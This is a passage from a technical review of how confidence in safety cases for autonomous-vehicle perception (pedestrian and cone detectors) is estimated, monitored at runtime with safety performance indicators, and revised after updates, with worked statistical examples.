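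The error in the formula has little effect on the average case, because they chose *n* to reproduce the average of 222 claims and answered doubts in six published arguments. With the correct formula, an *n* of about 1.64 gives the same 222. The average-case hours still round to 13, 14 and 26, and the worst case for Certus falls to about 8,300 decisions. The estimates for much larger or smaller arguments are less reliable because they aren't based on published arguments of those sizes.

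Even 26 hours would be a small part of the work on a large safety case. But the model assumes that one assessor makes each choice once, and it includes no time for getting a second opinion or defending the choices to a regulator. The model's average case also saves time by leaving most settings at their defaults, so the final number partly reflects what the software's designers considered normal. Nobody has tested whether an assessor would find more problems by spending the same hours on ordinary review.

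### What would a validation study need?

Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests. Different people who apply a technique to the same argument should get similar results. The result should not change much when different authors write acceptable arguments for the same system. And systems with high confidence scores should have fewer accidents than systems with low scores.

Comparing confidence with later accidents is the most direct test, but it requires a great deal of data. Suppose that 1% of high-confidence systems and 3% of low-confidence ones have a serious accident during the study. Researchers would need about 770 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If accidents were ten times rarer in both groups, they would need about 7,800. Most safety cases are confidential, and approvers should be keeping low-confidence systems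 out of service, so there might be very few of those to study.

Researchers could get answers sooner by studying claims further down in the argument. For example, assessors might state how sure they are that a detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians, and a large new test would then show whether that is true. If the ratings are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the claims rated 90% should turn out to be true. Very high ratings would still be hard to check. By the same reasoning as for failure-free tests, researchers would need 427 claims rated 99.3%, all of them true, to show with 95% confidence that such claims are true at least 99.3% of the time. The claims would also have to come from many different systems, since one bad dataset could make dozens of them false at once.

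Researchers could use planted flaws to test numerical methods as well as language models, by randomly assigning assessors to a numerical method or to ordinary review. Both groups would need the same number of hours, because extra time could otherwise explain any advantage. The assessors should not have designed the method, and the researchers should set the rule for accepting a system before the study begins. They could then compare how many flaws each group found and how many dangerous systems each accepted.

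Researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, so planted flaws don't include oversights like the omission of wheelchair users from a test set, which is dangerous because nobody thought of it. To include such oversights, researchers could take safety cases written before failures that surprised everyone involved and give them to assessors who don't know what happened. Companies would first have to release those cases, along with comparable ones for systems that never failed.

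## How should confidence change once the system is in use?

Assessors judge a safety argument before release, based on the conditions its authors expect. The argument can become invalid once the system is in service, even if nobody made a mistake in it. For example, if developers retrain the component, the argument describes a model that is no longer in use. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues list other causes: inputs can drift away from the training and test data, requirements can change, and new technology elsewhere in the vehicle can make one of the argument's assumptions false.

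Drift can make a claim false even if the detector doesn't change. The pedestrian detector that missed 4% of people by day and 30% at night meets its 7% limit if 5% of encounters happen at night. If owners start driving more in the evening and that share rises to 15%, the overall miss rate becomes 7.9%, which makes the claim false even though every test report is still accurate.

### Indicators and the claims they watch

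UL 4600 requires developers to look for such changes with safety performance indicators. Each indicator pairs a metric with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, that counts as evidence against the claim. Koopman and Kane (2021) explain in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* that a 1% miss rate on one camera is not an indicator by itself, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the vehicle drives.

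Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators measure things that tend to come before harm, such as how often a car enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian (Koopman, 2021). According to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. UL 4600 also recommends checking the predictions of leading indicators against what later happens.

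The pedestrian detector's safety case might have these indicators:

| Claim or assumption | Metric | Threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector is acceptably safe for emergency braking | Collisions with pedestrians per 100 million km | One | Lagging |
| It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres | Share missed in a sample of images that people label each week | 7% | Leading |
| The radar reports every pedestrian on a collision course | Pedestrians in the recordings whom the radar did not report | None | Leading |
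| The car is used only in daylight | Hours of operation after sunset | None | Leading |

Ratiu and colleagues point out that an indicator can stay within its threshold while its claim is false. If the weekly sample contained no wheelchair users, it would not reveal that the detector misses them.

Koopman and Kane note that if the safety case allows one incident per 100 million km, a single incident may be the one it allowed for. A fleet whose true incident rate equals this limit still has a 26% chance of two or more incidents in its first 100 million km. Somebody has to decide in advance how many incidents would be enough to reject the claim.

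### A runtime update, step by step

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use a leading indicator to change the confidence in a claim automatically. They ran their traffic-cone detector, a YOLOv8 network, in the CARLA driving simulator. The indicator belongs to the claim about the detector's performance, whose starting opinion comes from the test with 2,334 cones found and 106 missed. The method has five steps:

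1. In each frame, the monitor divides the number of missed cones within a set distance by the number of cones that are really there. Three misses among five cones give a ratio of 0.6.
2. A ratio of 0.5 or more makes the frame a violation. Any other frame is a success, including a frame with no cones.
3. After ten frames, the monitor converts the successes and violations into a subjective opinion about the indicator. Nine successes and one violation give a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.083 and an uncertainty of 0.167.
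4. The software fuses this with the opinion about the claim, which has the same effect as adding the ten frames to the earlier evidence.
5. The software then moves part of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator. The uncertainty stays the same.

The penalty in the last step comes from Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*, which brings defeaters into the calculation. If *b* is the belief after fusion and *d* is the disbelief in the indicator, the new belief is

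b × (1 − d)

A window without violations has *d* = 0, so it incurs no penalty and belief rises slowly.

In one simulated drive, the detector got several cones wrong, probably because other cones hid them. Belief in the claim dropped at once and then recovered slowly. By the end of the drive, both belief and uncertainty were lower than at the start. In a drive without violations, belief grew and uncertainty shrank. Much of the uncertainty remained after a short drive at night because it provided too few frames.

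These results confirm that the rule behaves as its designers intended. They don't show that the new figures are more accurate than the old ones, because nobody compared them with an independent measurement of how well the detector performed in each drive.

### Does the penalty improve on Bayes?

An ordinary Bayesian update stops after step 4. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues depart from it because they want violations to prompt immediate action but regard a lack of violations as only weak evidence of safety. The table compares the two rules on the same invented windows of ten frames. One pair of columns starts from the small invented test, with 22 cones found and one missed, and the other starts from the real test.

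| Violations in ten frames | Small test: ordinary | Small test: with penalty | Real test: ordinary | Real test: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the window | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| None | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| One | 0.886 | 0.812 | 0.956 | 0.876 |
| Ten | 0.629 | 0.105 | 0.952 | 0.159 |

The last row supports the departure from Bayes. A detector that did well on 2,440 cones has suddenly failed in every frame, and the ordinary update barely reacts because the old evidence outweighs the new. With the small test, ordinary belief even rises slightly after a violation, from 0.880 to 0.886, because the extra frames reduce the uncertainty. (The expected probability does fall, from 0.920 to 0.914.)

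Belief in the claim can rise after a violation despite the penalty, although Herd, Heinemann and colleagues state that it cannot. If an assessor starts with no evidence, a window with one violation raises belief from 0 to 0.69. The penalty lowers belief relative to the result of fusion, but the lowered belief may still be higher than it was before the window.

The size of the penalty is also hard to justify. One violation in a window turns a twelfth of all past successes into failures, which is fewer than three out of 31 in the small test but 195 out of 2,343 in the real one. Belief would then return to its starting level after two clean windows in the small test but only after about 440 in the real one, so the claim with more evidence takes far longer to recover. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues soften this effect by adding uncertainty to the starting opinion.

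The penalties accumulate over a long drive, so any steady rate of violations, however low, eventually pushes belief towards zero. Suppose the indicator holds in 999 of every 1,000 frames, and the violations are evenly spaced. Starting from the small test, belief falls below 0.5 after about 17,000 frames, or less than half an hour at ten frames a second. After 100,000 frames it is about 0.11, with hardly any uncertainty left, whereas the ordinary update gives 0.999.

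The penalised figure can therefore serve as an alarm, but not as an estimate of how well the detector works. An operator could get an equally fast alarm from the latest window alone and keep an ordinary estimate beside it. The operator could also give old evidence less weight over time, as Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest for indicators without fresh data. This would make the ordinary update react faster.

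The monitor's definition of success matters as much as the choice of rule. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never violate the indicator, so belief in a claim that rests on 96% recall would keep rising. After the small test, 1,000 frames of empty road would also raise belief from 0.880 to 0.997, even though they contain no cones to detect. Counting individual cones and skipping empty frames would avoid both problems.

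### Windows that are not independent

The method assumes that the windows do not overlap and are independent. Preventing overlap is easy, but neighbouring windows are correlated, like neighbouring test images, because each window lasts only one second at ten frames a second. If a single row of badly hidden cones causes violations in every frame for three seconds, the belief based on the small test falls from 0.880 to 0.002. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues plan to model this correlation in later work.

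Treating frames as independent can also hide the most dangerous failures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software keeps a detected object until the detector has missed it in nine frames in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If a detector missed 6% of objects independently in each frame, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be less than one in 10<sup>17</sup>. Such a run is a realistic danger only because whatever causes one miss, such as glare, usually causes the next one too.

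A count over ten frames can also hide such a run. Seven misses at the end of one window and seven at the start of the next form a run of 14, but they produce the same two opinions as seven scattered misses in each window. For this hazard, the longest run of misses would be a better metric.

### Counting misses without the right answers

The simulator has the position of every cone, but a car on a real road has no such data about its surroundings. If its detector misses a pedestrian, the car may have no record that anyone was there.

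Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tried to recognise a detector's misses from its internal activity. They left a lidar-based detector unchanged and calculated five simple statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, for each channel of several internal layers. A small second network used these statistics over four frames to estimate whether the detector had missed at least one road user in the area ahead. They trained this monitor on labelled recordings, but it needs no labels in operation.

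They tested it on 6,019 frames, of which 918 contained a miss. Given one frame with a miss and one without, the best version rated the frame with the miss as more suspicious 70.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for a version that looked at single frames. The detector's own scores did so only 43.6% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and therefore have higher top scores. A low detector score is therefore a poor sign of a missed object, which may have no score at all.

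To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor also raised an alarm on 76% of the other frames. Only about 18% of its alarms would then be correct, hardly better than the 15% expected from flagging frames at random. If the cone detector's update rule used these alarms, confidence in the detector would collapse even if the detector were perfect.

An operator could try to subtract the expected false alarms from the total number of alarms. But if the false alarm rate were two percentage points higher on a new road than in testing, the operator would overestimate the share of frames with a miss by about nine percentage points. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight supervisory signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

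A slower but more reliable method is to have people label a random sample of recordings. Developers can collect the recordings in shadow mode, in which a component processes real sensor data without influencing the vehicle. They must also note the conditions correctly. In the CUBICS study, Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some results from clear days to foggy dawns. Because there were few real results for fog, even a small share of misassigned ones visibly raised the estimate for fog.

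### Safety cases that change with the system

A dynamic assurance case is one that people keep up to date throughout the system's life. In Diemert's definition, its reasoning, evidence and measurements change with the system, and people reassess confidence after every change to decide whether the system may enter or remain in service.

Diemert's Certus method lets authors include indicators in the rules for calculating confidence. In an example about adaptive cruise control, one defeater is that the function might affect the car's electronics in unintended ways, and an indicator counts suspicious events. When the count rises from nine a month to more than ten, belief in the defeater becomes "very high" and the top claim drops to "very opposed", so the function no longer meets the condition for staying in service.

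This makes the reason for the drop easy to trace, but the outcome depends heavily on the threshold. If events occur independently at an unchanged average of nine a month, about 29% of months will have more than ten by chance. Diemert's indicators can have an intermediate "warning" level, which could trigger an investigation before the top claim changes.

Recent work automates parts of this process. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. PRISM, one of the two verification programs used, calculates probabilities from a mathematical model of the robot. When PRISM's results or the properties it checks change, the tool rewrites the corresponding part of the GSN argument. Engineers still have to link the second program's results by hand.

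The rest of the framework is a proposal. A claim would reopen when confidence in it fell below a set level, such as 0.95. After a software update, another tool would classify claims as valid, invalid or uncertain, and engineers would decide which evidence to replace first based on its cost and importance for safety.

In the driverless train project, the developers' software pipeline added new test evidence to the safety case automatically. An independent assessor was still meant to examine each version, focusing on the latest changes. Such tools keep evidence current, but people must decide whether the evidence supports the claim. Diemert warns that writing arguments automatically could remove much of their value, which comes from making experts think through the system.

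### Evidence from the previous version

Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that every software update could invalidate earlier experience, and suggests that updates may come weekly. Suppose a fleet drives a million km a week, gets a new version every week, and has no accidents. By the 3/p rule, a week's driving supports 95% confidence that the rate is at most three accidents per million km. Supporting a limit of one per 100 million km with the same confidence would require 300 million accident-free km on a single version, which would take this fleet nearly six years.

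According to a reply in the same discussion, the assumption of an unchanging system is indeed normally wrong, but it is useful as a best case. If an assessor treats a year of weekly versions as one system, the fleet has 52 million km without an accident, which supports an upper limit on the accident rate of about one per 17 million km. A company that claimed one per 100 million km on this record would be overclaiming even under the most favourable assumption.

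After an update, a hazard analysis or a record of how often people drive at night may still apply, because it mostly describes the world. Test results and indicator data are less likely to apply because they describe a particular model. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires developers to record which configuration each set of indicator data came from, and to consider whether the indicators themselves need updating. A monitor like TRIM would also need new tests, since retraining the detector can change the internal activity that the monitor was trained on.

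Developers can replace part of the lost evidence by running the new version on stored recordings. This works well for checking whether the new version finds the same pedestrians, if nobody used the recordings for training. It works less well for testing how the whole car behaves, because if the new version brakes earlier, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened.

### Who should act when confidence falls?

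When a car is about to hit somebody, the vehicle itself has to respond, for example with a guard that brakes, because there is no time to revise a safety case. The people who run the fleet should handle falling confidence in a claim. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues expect safety managers to respond by adjusting settings, excluding certain situations or adding human supervision. Engineers would collect data and retrain the model, while regulators would review periodic summaries.

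They also suggest acting only when a drop in confidence has lasted some time, so that operators don't keep reversing their decisions. This is sensible, but it weakens the case for an immediate penalty, since people would wait before acting anyway.

Restrictions can range from driving more slowly to avoiding certain areas or, in an extreme case, grounding the whole fleet. Ratiu and colleagues note that the time available depends on the increase in risk and the size of the fleet. If a fault causes one accident per million km, 100,000 cars each driving 40 km a day will have about four accidents a day while analysts look for the cause. The operator of a fleet that large needs the authority to restrict it before the analysis is complete. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) similarly argues that developers must respond to every incident, including near misses, rather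 than wait for several fatal crashes to establish a trend.

Stopping is not always the safest choice when a system's safety case is no longer valid. Diemert gives the example of a hospital information system, where closing the hospital might do more harm than continuing to use the system. Somebody then has to compare the risk of stopping with the risk of continuing.

Ratiu and colleagues propose additional indicators to check whether the monitoring itself works. One detects accidents that no lower-level indicator warned of, which means the existing indicators have a gap. Another detects when new violations of an indicator arrive before analysts have finished with the previous ones. They recommend immediate contingency measures when this happens, because the analysts can no longer keep up.
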